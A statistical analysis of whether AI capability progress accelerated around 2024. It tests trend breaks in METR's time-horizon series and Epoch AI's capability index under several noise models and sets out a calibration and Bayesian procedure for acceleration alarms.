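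| Releases after the break | Independent noise | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 13% |

The two noise models give similar false positive rates just after the break, because two scores are too few to estimate a slope well. After two years, the false positives have almost disappeared under independent noise, but more than half of them remain under a random walk. Even an unlimited number of releases after the break would leave a false positive rate of 10%, because the eight earlier releases may by chance have shown an unusually slow pace.

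Detection would also take longer. Under a random walk, the standard error of the average step is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt T$, so eight times the noise requires 64 times as many years for the same precision, compared with four times as many under independent noise. A simulation that varied only the size of independent noise could not have shown this.

The assumption of independence is especially important because the number of simulated models is so large. With sixty models a year, independent noise averages out quickly, but a lasting shock shared by the whole field, such as a new training method, would not. Some would call such a shock a real acceleration. Whether to call it that may not matter to a forecaster interested in next year's scores, but it does matter for a safety threshold meant to detect a lasting change of pace.

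### Orban's jolt detector

A second simulation reports much better error rates. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, looks for something more demanding than an acceleration. A "jolt" is a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. The detector smooths the series, estimates its derivatives and combines three kinds of evidence: the ratio of peaks in the curve, its match to an expected pattern and how long the signal lasts. Orban tested it on artificial series and reported these rates:

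| Noise | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

Orban gives no numerical noise levels, so "high" noise here could be lower than Ho and colleagues' baseline. The paper also doesn't specify whether the noise is independent, how many observations each series has, how many series the simulation used or what the detector's thresholds are. Each of these can change a false positive rate severalfold, so a forecaster with ten frontier models cannot tell whether the 5% rate, the 15% rate or neither applies.

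The two columns add up to exactly 100% in every row, so the detector's rate of missed jolts equals its rate of false alarms. That would happen if Orban had adjusted the thresholds separately for each noise level until the two error rates were equal. The paper charts error rates across detector settings but doesn't say how Orban chose the settings used for the table. A forecaster with a real series doesn't know the noise level, so can't tune a detector this way. Settings chosen because they did well on certain simulated series will tend to do worse on new ones.

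The definition of a jolt causes a more basic problem. Orban contrasts jolts with ordinary exponential growth, but an exponential curve $C=e^{kt}$ has the third derivative $k^3e^{kt}$, which is always positive. Orban's normalised measure of a jolt,

$$J=\frac{1}{C}\,\frac{d^3C}{dt^3}$$

then equals $k^3$ for as long as the growth continues. METR's time horizon, plotted in minutes, would therefore count as a sustained jolt even if its doubling time never changed. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shrink. The simulations did include exponential series, and the detector's other criteria may have rejected them, but the table doesn't separate false positives by type of growth. A second measure in the paper, $C'''C/(C'C'')$, would make a better basis for a test, since it equals 1 for every exponential curve and a forecaster could test whether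 it exceeds 1.

Third derivatives are also very hard to estimate from short series. With evenly spaced scores, the third difference is

$$y_{i+3}-3y_{i+2}+3y_{i+1}-y_i$$

If each score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this combination has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}\,\sigma$, or about $4.5\sigma$. For the ten invented scores, the third differences are −6, 3, 2, −4, 8, −7 and −3, which are only noise. Smoothing reduces the swings, but it also makes neighbouring values more alike, so a chance rise lasts longer. A detector that treats duration as evidence may then count the effect of its own smoothing. Orban fairly presents the work as a check of the method, with real data still to come. The table doesn't support using the detector on existing series.

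### Detectors with no measured false positive rate

No other published simulation of AI capability series seems to measure how often a detector reports an acceleration when there is none, or to vary how long the noise persists. Epoch AI's two later analyses of its index used other checks, which measure different things.

For its two-piece fit, Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, required the two lines to meet, and kept the date with the best fit. It then drew 2,000 new sets of frontier models from the original ones, with replacement, and compared one line with two on each set. The comparison favored two lines in most of these resamples, so the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. But resampling can't show how often a constant trend would produce such a bend, because every resample comes from data that already contain it. Most resamples would reproduce the bend even if noise had created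 it.

The missing rate can be estimated roughly. The analysis chose between the two shapes using the Schwarz criterion and the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less. For 17 evenly spaced releases with a constant trend and independent noise, and a search over the middle 80% of the dates, the Akaike criterion would select a bend up to about a third of the time and the Schwarz criterion up to about one time in six. Half of these false bends would be slowdowns. Persistent noise would raise both rates.

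In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI switched to comparing forecasts. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. This method is less likely than a comparison of fits to favor a curve that bends to follow past noise, since such a curve will usually predict badly. But successive tests share most of their data, and a single lasting jump can repeatedly worsen the straight line's predictions. To see which curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. Running the whole procedure on artificial series with a constant pace would show how often a curved trend ranks first by chance.

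*Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) offers a model for such an experiment from another field. It tested methods for finding a change in a proportion or rate, and varied both the persistence of the noise and the length of the series. In one case with highly persistent noise and 100 observations, a regression with autocorrelation-corrected standard errors detected a small change 72% of the time, compared with 47% for the new method under study. The older method's advantage was illusory, because its standard errors were too small and it also raised more false alarms in the same conditions. With another kind of persistent noise, the new method's power fell from 54% to 34% as the series grew from 100 to 400 observations. More data should make a change easier to find, so some of the detections in the shorter series may also have been spurious.

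Ho and colleagues published their code, so a forecaster could adapt it to run a similar experiment on their detector. The most informative changes would be to reduce the number of releases until about four a year set records, replace the independent noise with AR(1) noise and a random walk, and count false alarms separately for a single check and for repeated checks.

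## The evidence for an acceleration since 2024 under different noise models

The best-known trend break in AI progress came in 2024, when METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both seem to have started rising faster. People conclude from this that progress has been faster since then, and that it is still speeding up. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, though weaker than the published fits suggest, but there is little evidence for the second.

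### The published estimates

METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the doubling time at around seven months over the previous six years. METR was the first to suggest, in its paper, that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues quote METR's doubling time for the faster period as four months, a slope ratio of 1.75.

METR fits separate trend lines to the data since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, and compares their doubling times, without searching for a break date. How much the doubling times differ depends on the task suite. On the old suite, the 95% interval was 162 to 223 days for the full record and 129 to 211 days from 2023 on, so they overlapped widely. On the new suite, the interval from 2023 on is 107 to 161 days, just below the old suite's interval for the full record. METR gives no interval for the estimate from 2024 on,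 which fell from 109 days to 89 with the change of suite. Like TasteVal's, METR's published intervals cover only measurement error.

Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from the data and found it in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on the public index, extended back to December 2021, and got almost the same date and ratio of slopes. By resampling the models, Epoch AI obtained 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. An update by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest instead of searching for a break.

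| Analysis | Data | Method | Pace before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | One line for each start date | Doubling in 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Early version of the ECI | Two-piece line, date searched | 0.35, then 0.69 units a year |
| Epoch AI, on data to December 2025 | ECI, 17 frontier models | Two joined lines, date searched | 8.3, then 15.5 points a year |
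| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI since March 2023, 23 models | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 6 and 14 points a year |

All four analyses fit straight lines without allowing for noise that carries over from one model to the next.

### The break under independent noise

Epoch AI doesn't report an F statistic for its break, but the published Akaike scores imply one. They are 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the two joined lines. With 17 models, those scores mean that the bend reduces the sum of squared residuals by 42%, which gives an F of about 10, or a t statistic of 3.2. If Epoch AI had chosen April 2024 in advance, the p-value would be 0.7%. Accounting for the search over dates raises it to about 4%, assuming the releases are evenly spaced.

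Under the most favourable noise model, the break is barely significant. Epoch AI's summary makes the evidence seem stronger, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 from the Akaike criterion and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the Schwarz criterion. Both count the break date as one extra parameter, which understates how much flexibility the model gains from searching for the best date.

Moderate carry-over from one model to the next is enough to make the acceleration statistically insignificant. If half of each departure from the trend persisted to the next model, the t statistic would fall to roughly 1.9, before any correction for the search. Under a random walk, it would fall to 1.0, according to the rule of thumb for evenly spaced releases.

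That rule is crude here because the releases are very unevenly spaced and the early scores are unreliable. Epoch AI itself urges caution about anything before 2023. The September 2026 table allows a better check.

### The break under a random walk

The table lists 18 models that set a new overall record between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 126.2, and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.5. Suppose shocks accumulate steadily with time and never fade. The best estimate of the pace in each period is then the gain $g$ divided by the length $T$, and the test for a change is

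$$t=\frac{g_2/T_2-g_1/T_1}{\hat\sigma_{\text{yr}}\sqrt{1/T_1+1/T_2}}$$

where $\hat\sigma_{\text{yr}}$, the size of a year's shocks, comes from the scatter of the steps. It is between 4.4 and 5.1 points, depending on the break date. The results for three plausible dates are:

| Last model of the earlier period | Points a year before | Points a year after | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 1% |
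| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 19% |

The evidence for a break is stronger than the rule of thumb suggested. A break in spring or early summer is statistically significant even if the noise is a random walk, provided the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. A forecaster who searched the data for the date would need a t statistic of about 3.0, and none of these dates gives one that high.

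The second and third rows differ because of a single step. The first reasoning model on the frontier, o1-mini, beat the previous record by 6.6 points. Counting that step as the first of the new era gives a p-value of 2%, and counting it as the last of the old era gives 19%. Its successor, o1, added another 6.0 points three months later. If both steps were a one-off gain, a fair comparison leaves them out. The pace then rises from 3.0 to 13.4 points a year, with a t statistic of 2.0 and a p-value of 7%. Some of the acceleration therefore seems to be a change of slope, but a forecaster who assumes a random walk can still doubt it.

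Measurement error inflates the estimated shocks, which makes the test too cautious. For example, o3 came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points higher, and that short step alone accounts for about a fifth of the estimated variance. The choice of starting point has the opposite effect. The series starts at GPT-4, an exceptional model, which makes growth in the baseline period look slow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for far longer than any other model. Almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it, by 0.3 points.

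Adding one earlier model, GPT-3.5, doesn't change the result much. GPT-3.5 came out a year before GPT-4 and scores about 7 points lower in Epoch AI's earlier table. Including it raises the pace before June 2024 from 3.0 to 4.8 points a year but also roughly doubles the length of the baseline, and the resulting t statistic is 2.7.

The slow baseline matters more for the size of the acceleration. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages a flat year and a fast one. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points, and reasoning models have improved only about a quarter faster than that. The residuals show the same pattern. GPT-4 lies 3 points above Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, the next five models lie below the line, and the last four lie above it. Either non-reasoning models had also sped up by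 2024, or GPT-4 was a large upward shock and the field took a year to catch up.

### Why the break comes before the reasoning models

Many people attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, but the best-fitting break falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's interval for the break, 19 August, is before that release. The mismatch probably comes from the method rather than from a problem with the explanation.

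Epoch AI's joined lines have to meet at the break. If progress jumped and then continued on a steeper slope, joined lines could reach the higher level in time only if the steeper slope began before the jump. On the day o1-mini came out, the September 2026 reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. The reasoning line is steeper by 7.8 points a year, so the two cross about seven months earlier, at the beginning of February 2024. A joined fit would therefore tend to find a break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed before September 2024.

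A dating problem may have shifted the result in the same direction. The data behind the joined fit list Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132.3, four points above a record set eleven days earlier. The newer table separates two versions of the model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from late September with a score of 132.7.

The break date therefore can't show which cause produced the acceleration. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning model" is an imprecise label, because developers expanded both reinforcement learning and the computation used to answer questions over the same few months.

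### How persistent the noise has been since 2024

No one has published an estimate of how much of each departure from the trend carries over to the next model, but the September table is detailed enough to calculate one. The 13 reasoning models that set records scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points. The correlation between each residual and the next is 0.02. Fitting a line biases this correlation downward, and correcting for that raises it to about 0.26, with a standard error of around 0.3.

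In a series this short, even a pure random walk would produce an uncorrected estimate of only 0.4 or 0.5 on average, so a value near zero is only mild evidence against a random walk. Since late 2024, knowing that one model beat the trend has been little help in predicting whether the next would. Measurement error certainly contributes to this, and selection could too, because a model enters the series only if it beats the last record.

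A model that combines small, short-lived departures from the trend with rare, large shocks that last seems more realistic than any single noise model. The arrival of reasoning models was one of these large shocks. Under this combined model, independent noise is a reasonable assumption when testing whether the pace has changed *within* the reasoning era, but not when comparing that era with the one before it, because the large shock falls between them. A forecaster would need several such shocks on record to know how often they occur, and the index contains one or perhaps two.

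### METR's series under a random walk

The same test gives a weaker result for METR's time horizon. On the old task suite, the horizon rose from 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 to 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later. It doubled 1.9 times a year up to November 2023 and 2.5 times a year after that. The t statistic is about 1, based on the scatter of the steps between record-setting models and leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out only five days before Opus 4.5.

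Using the new suite's estimates wherever METR lists them changes the two rates to 1.6 and 3.2 doublings a year. This raises the slope ratio from 1.3 to almost 2 and the t statistic to 1.6, with a p-value of about 17%.

Nearly all of this change comes from METR's lower estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4. Because that model ends the earlier period and begins the later one, a lower score makes growth look slower in the first period and faster in the second. In a test that assumes lasting shocks, the scores between the ends of each period cancel out, so the result depends on only three measurements and is sensitive to errors in any of them. A regression depends less on any one score because it uses more models, but it assumes that their departures from the trend are unrelated.

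### Comparing eight curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's April 2026 report approached the question through prediction. It took four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
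- a line with at most one break, chosen by the Schwarz criterion
- five smooth curves that bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

The first training window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI scored each curve by its root-mean-square error over the next six months, a period it had chosen beforehand, and repeated this as the window grew. In an informal stability check, it dropped single observations or blocks of days and also counted a curve among the best if it overtook the winner in at least 5% of these cases.

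Two separate lines did best for the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index, with a jump in level and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the growth rate. A single straight line did best for WeirdML.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: record-setters only, all the main releases of three large developers, and two daily versions of the frontier. One daily version draws a straight line between successive records, so that a cluster of releases doesn't look like a sudden gain in capability. The conclusions held in all four versions. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which models are included, but all four versions contain the same jump.

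The ECI part of the comparison covers less than two years of predictions, so it contains at most three non-overlapping six-month periods. The straight line failed badly in the first. Epoch AI later estimated that the non-reasoning trend stood at 134.3 in December 2024, when o1 was released with a score of 142.7. Every window that closed in the six months before that release would include some version of this miss.

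The separate lines also have the advantage of hindsight. No reasoning models existed when the first windows closed, so a forecaster at the time could not have fitted a line to them or known that the label would matter. Epoch AI doesn't explain how it handled those windows.

A more serious omission is the random walk with drift. All eight curves run through the middle of the historical data, whereas a random-walk forecast starts from the latest record and adds the average past pace, so it adjusts to a jump immediately. A straight line fitted to the overall records up to o1 in the September 2026 table predicts 140.9 for June 2025, which is below o1's own score. The random walk predicts 147.3, close to the actual record of 147.5.

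So the straight line's poor forecasts don't show that assuming a constant average pace gives poor forecasts. The random walk had one large miss, of 11 points, when it started from June 2024 with no reasoning models in its data. Its later forecasts were all slightly too low, by 0.2 points from December 2024, 0.8 from June 2025 and 2.2 from December 2025. A real increase in pace would produce this pattern as the slow early period gradually loses weight in the average. But three errors of this size are also compatible with chance, given that the frontier models' own 90% intervals are 3 to 6 points wide.

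### Moss's four curves

Moss's Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data found no evidence favouring an accelerating curve over a straight one, which seems to contradict Epoch AI. Moss fitted a single model to all the task results. In this model, each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, and ability follows one of four shapes over time: linear, quadratic, power-law or saturating. The linear shape gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's estimate since 2023.

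The four shapes are similar over the past but diverge soon after it. For a horizon of 125 years, a level that Moss takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario for automated coding, the mean date is July 2032 with the linear shape (interval June 2031 to October 2033) and December 2029 with the quadratic one (July 2028 to March 2032). The intervals overlap only slightly. The saturating curve almost never reaches that level. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date.

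The two analyses mostly answer different questions, so both can be right. Epoch AI tested whether growth was faster after the break than before it. Moss mainly used METR's new suite, and remarks in the discussion under *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the known break falls roughly at the start of that dataset. Comparing curves on it therefore tests whether growth has kept accelerating since the break. Moss did not fit a line with a break, even after adding the older models.

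Moss's measure of fit also doesn't distinguish well between the four trend shapes. It estimates how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting, and the shapes differ by at most about 6 points in scores that reflect thousands of task attempts. If the held-out results are single tasks, as is usual with this measure, the model can predict them from the same AI system's performance on all the other tasks. The shape of the trend then hardly matters, so the scores will almost certainly be similar. Holding out the newest AI systems entirely would be a harder test and closer to what a forecaster needs.

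The replies from people connected with METR dealt mostly with the level of the horizon. Moss had calculated that METR overstates the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. Thomas Kwa answered that METR's fitted curves already account for most of that variation. For the newest model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's estimates of 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. The two models probably disagree because Moss treated estimated human times as if they were as reliable as measured ones. The statistician recalled that, on some tasks with both kinds of time, only about 60% of the estimates were within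 a factor of three of the measured time.

Even a tenfold error of this kind would move Moss's dates by no more than about a year, because it shifts the whole series up or down. The error would affect the acceleration only if it grew over time, as errors in the estimated times of the longest tasks might.

### How much the metrics corroborate one another

Three metrics that agree sound like three pieces of evidence. If $k$ metrics each give a t statistic of $t$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the combined statistic is

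$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If three metrics each have a t statistic of 2, their combined statistic is 3.5 when they are uncorrelated, which would be very strong evidence, but only 2.1 when each pair has a correlation of 0.8.

The metrics' errors are probably highly correlated, for reasons that depend on the type of error. The metrics score largely the same models, so if o1 was a lucky success that later models inherited, it raised every series at once, and adding more metrics would never reveal the luck. Agreement between metrics does provide some evidence against measurement error, because a bad batch of tasks in METR's suite has no direct effect on Epoch AI's ECI. But the metrics' measurement errors are not fully independent. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which Epoch AI also uses to calculate the ECI, and a shift towards more discriminating tasks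 could have produced a bend in both the ECI and METR's series.

The metrics also agree less closely than summaries suggest. Using its two-piece fit, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons from October 2024, compared with a 90% speed-up in the ECI from April 2024.

WeirdML is the only metric that did not accelerate, and it could have been the most informative because it tests something different. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't specially trained them for these conditions. Epoch AI suggests that this is why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. If that is right, the acceleration is real but doesn't extend to AI progress as a whole.

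The low power that Epoch AI mentions is due to WeirdML's slope as well as the short baseline. The slope is one of the shallower ones in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the newer Bayesian version of the index. Going from 20% to 80% on WeirdML takes about 35 ECI points, compared with 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The same improvement in a model therefore moves the WeirdML score much less, and noise of a given size hides more of the improvement. The result is compatible both with no acceleration and with one as large as the ECI's.

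### Whether progress is still accelerating

The index has risen at a nearly constant rate since reasoning models arrived. It gained 14.8 points a year over the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year over the next ten months, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

A line fitted to the six records up to GPT-5 has a slope of 14.0, and a line fitted to the seven after it has a slope of 18.3. With independent noise, the difference has a t statistic of 2.1 and a p-value of about 7%. In June 2026, a hint like this would have led to talk of a new acceleration. By the middle of September, the steeper line would have reached about 168. Epoch AI's single line, fitted to models up to June, projected 165.8, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 162 to 171. The next record, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

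One score can't rule out the steeper slope, because 168 also lies well inside the interval. But the public index gives no evidence that the pace has risen since late 2024, and a doubling should have been detectable. If the noise is independent, the difference between the two fitted slopes has a standard error of about 2 points a year, so a doubling would be unmistakable. If shocks persist, the standard error of the difference in average pace is about 7 points a year, and a doubling would still be detectable a little more than half the time.

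METR's series is more compatible with a continuing acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 and found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success but on it, or a little below, at 80%. Globaia, a website that tracks such measurements, puts the time horizon of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 17 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days would predict about 15 hours by Mythos's release, and 196 days would predict fewer than 9. The Mythos result therefore supports the faster trend since 2024 without requiring a still faster one. It can't support much more than that, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

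Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos were chance and an unusually large training run, which would bring forward gains that later models would otherwise have made. Outside estimates put Mythos about on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version of the index showed it moving ahead by six months' progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. If so, whether Mythos counts as an acceleration could depend on which tasks an index includes.

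The main evidence for a recent acceleration is METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. It concerns one company, and Globaia reports that it exceeds Anthropic's own figure mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Data on public models can't confirm or refute it yet, because an acceleration inside one laboratory would appear in Epoch's index only after the laboratory released those models, and only if they outperformed all others.

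## Setting thresholds and probabilities for a forecast

A forecaster can find the error rates of a test on a particular series by simulation, ideally before looking at the result.

### A calibration procedure

1. Write down the series, its start and end dates, the break date (or the range to search), how many times the test will run, and the smallest change that would matter. Decide also what to do if the series ends or its scale changes. METR added models to its time-horizon plot one by one until May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and then stopped.
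2. Choose one test statistic and one rule for which models count.
3. List several plausible noise models. Set the size of the noise in each so that its simulated series scatter around a straight line about as much as past scores did.
4. For each noise model, simulate 10,000 series with the real release dates and a constant pace. Put every one through the whole procedure, including any search for a break, any repeated checks and any rule that keeps only record-setters.
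5. For each noise model, find the value that only 5% of the simulated results exceed. This is the threshold for a 5% false positive rate.
6. Simulate again with the change that matters built in, and count how often the result exceeds the threshold. If this power is low under every plausible noise model, wait for more data.
7. Run the test on the real series, and report the result under each noise model.

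An estimated false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 simulations and 0.7 with 1,000. Error from the assumed noise model is much larger. Simulating with parameters estimated from the data is guaranteed to give the right error rate only as the series becomes long. *MSTest* (2024), a paper on software for simulation-based tests, states this limit for its own "local" method. Running more simulations doesn't fix this problem, so the third step uses several noise models instead of one fitted to a dozen points.

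### Twelve releases

Suppose one developer's flagship models gain about 12 points a year on some index, and past scores scatter around a straight-line fit by 2 points. The developer announces that AI agents will do most of its research from month 15. A forecaster decides to test once, after the twelfth model, whether progress has been faster since that month. The test will include every flagship model, whether or not it sets a record. The forecaster wants to detect a doubling of the pace, or 12 extra points a year. The test statistic is the change in slope between two fitted line segments that meet at month 15.

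For a single break date and noise of known size, the simulation's answers can be calculated directly. Like the slope itself, the estimated change of slope is a weighted sum of the scores, here with weights $w_i$, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat c)=\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the departure of release $i$ from the trend. The forecaster considers four noise models. In the AR(1) model, departures have a correlation of 0.6 over three months. The last model has small independent noise plus a single jump of 6 points, about the size of the steps to o1-mini and o1 on Epoch AI's index, which is equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring releases.

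| Noise model | Size of noise, in points | False positives with a threshold of 5.4 | Threshold for 5% | Power for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0 | 5% | 5.4 | 98% |
| AR(1) | 2.7 | 17% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Random walk with drift | 4.6 per year | 20% | 10.8 | 57% |
| One jump plus independent noise | 6 and 1.0 | 26% | 8.9 | 59% |

All four noise models leave an average scatter of about 2 points around a straight line, so the forecaster can't use past scatter to choose between them. But a threshold set correctly for independent noise produces three to five times too many false alarms under the other three. The jump model is the worst case because the effect of a jump depends so much on its timing. A jump between months 19 and 22 adds 8 points a year to the estimated change of slope, even though the pace never changed.

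Only now does the forecaster look at the scores:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 113 | 115 | 117 | 122 | 124 | 131 | 135 |

The broken line rises by 10.1 points a year before month 15 and 20.1 after it, so the estimated change is 9.9 points a year. An ordinary regression gives this change a t statistic of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.3%. In the calibrated test, this change exceeds the threshold under three of the noise models but not under the random walk.

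If the forecaster had used the data to choose the break date from months 10, 15 and 19, the cut-off under independent noise would have risen from 1.64 standard errors to about 1.9.

A forecaster who wants a single threshold could use the highest, 10.8, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% under all four noise models. The power is then between 50% and 64%. Adding more pessimistic noise models would raise the threshold and reduce the power further. Hill (2015), in *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter*, describes a similar problem, in which taking the largest p-value over all possible values of an unknown quantity, such as a break date, can leave a test with almost no power. Hill recommends smoothing over the values instead. The equivalent for noise models is to weight them by plausibility, which is easier with probabilities than with thresholds.

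### From an alarm to a probability

A p-value is not the probability that progress has kept its old pace. To get from an alarm to the probability of an acceleration, the forecaster also needs a prior, the probability assigned to an acceleration before the test. If the prior is $\pi$, the power is $P$ and the false positive rate is $\alpha$, then by Bayes' rule

$$\Pr(\text{acceleration}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi P}{\pi P+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

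One trend break in the three and a half years that Epoch AI's index covers would suggest a chance of about one in four in any given year, so 20% is a reasonable prior for a year's data. Suppose a detector also has 90% power. These are the results for the lowest, average and highest false positive rates that Ho and colleagues measured, with an ordinary 5% test for comparison:

| False positive rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
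|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

At the average rate, most alarms are false, but the absence of an alarm is still informative because the detector misses few real accelerations. With a false positive rate of 38%, an alarm raises a 5% prior probability of acceleration to 11% and a 50% prior to 70%. Two people who agree about the detector's error rates but start from different priors can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

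An alarm records only that the estimate crossed a line, and throws away how far. The likelihood ratio keeps this information. It is the probability density of the actual estimate if the pace doubled, divided by its density if the pace stayed the same. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For the estimate of 9.9 and a prior of 20%:

| Noise model | Chance of 9.9 or more with no change | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a doubling |
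|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 73 | 95% |
| AR(1) | 4.0% | 4.3 | 52% |
| Random walk with drift | 6.6% | 3.0 | 42% |
| One jump plus independent noise | 1.8% | 2.2 | 35% |

The last row has a smaller p-value than the two above it but gives the weakest evidence of a doubling. If the series contains a jump, 9.9 is an unusual result at a constant pace, but it is also fairly unusual when the pace doubles, because the jump would normally push the estimate well above or below 12.

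To combine the noise models into one likelihood ratio, the forecaster divides the weighted average of the densities with a doubling by the weighted average of the densities without one. With equal weights, the ratio is 4.7 and the probability of a doubling is 54%. Cutting the weight on independent noise to 10% and sharing the rest equally lowers the probability to about 47%. The forecaster should report the row for each noise model as well as the average, because a reader who is sure that shocks last will want the 42% figure.

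This calculation allows only two possibilities, the old pace and exactly double. Smaller accelerations are probably more common than doublings, and an estimate of 9.9 fits many of them well. A fuller version would spread the prior over a range of changes.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A 5% false positive rate is a convention, and nothing about AI forecasting makes it the right one. If a missed acceleration costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, acting on an alarm pays when the probability of an acceleration exceeds $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$. When missing an acceleration is four times as costly, this is 20%. For an estimate with normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$, and a change $\delta$ that matters, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

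$$c^*=\frac{\delta}{2}+\frac{s^2}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

For the twelve releases under a random walk, with a prior of 20%:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16.0 | 0.8% | 27% |
| Equal | 11.0 | 5% | 56% |
| 4 times | 6.0 | 18% | 82% |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 34% | 92% |

In this example, the conventional 5% false positive rate happens to suit someone who considers a false positive and a miss equally bad, while a rate like Ho and colleagues' 38% would suit someone who thinks a miss is roughly ten times worse.

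The argument for a sensitive alarm is that missing a real acceleration could delay safety measures and leave forecasts years out of date. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI were speeding up the work of Anthropic's staff fourfold, AI progress would run 1.75 times as fast. The author's median date for automating coding would then move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. The author thinks a fourfold speed-up is very unlikely, but if it were real, learning of it a year late would use up most of those 1.3 years.

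A sensitive alarm also does little harm if it only triggers a closer look, which is the use Ho and colleagues recommend for their detector. Suppose an alarm with the 38% false positive rate leads to a separate check that supports 80% of real accelerations and 20% of false ones. If the check supports the alarm, the probability of a real acceleration rises from 37% to 70%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 13%. The two stages together have a false positive rate of 7.6% and a power of 72%, as long as their errors are unrelated. A check on a second benchmark that includes the same lucky model would not meet that condition.

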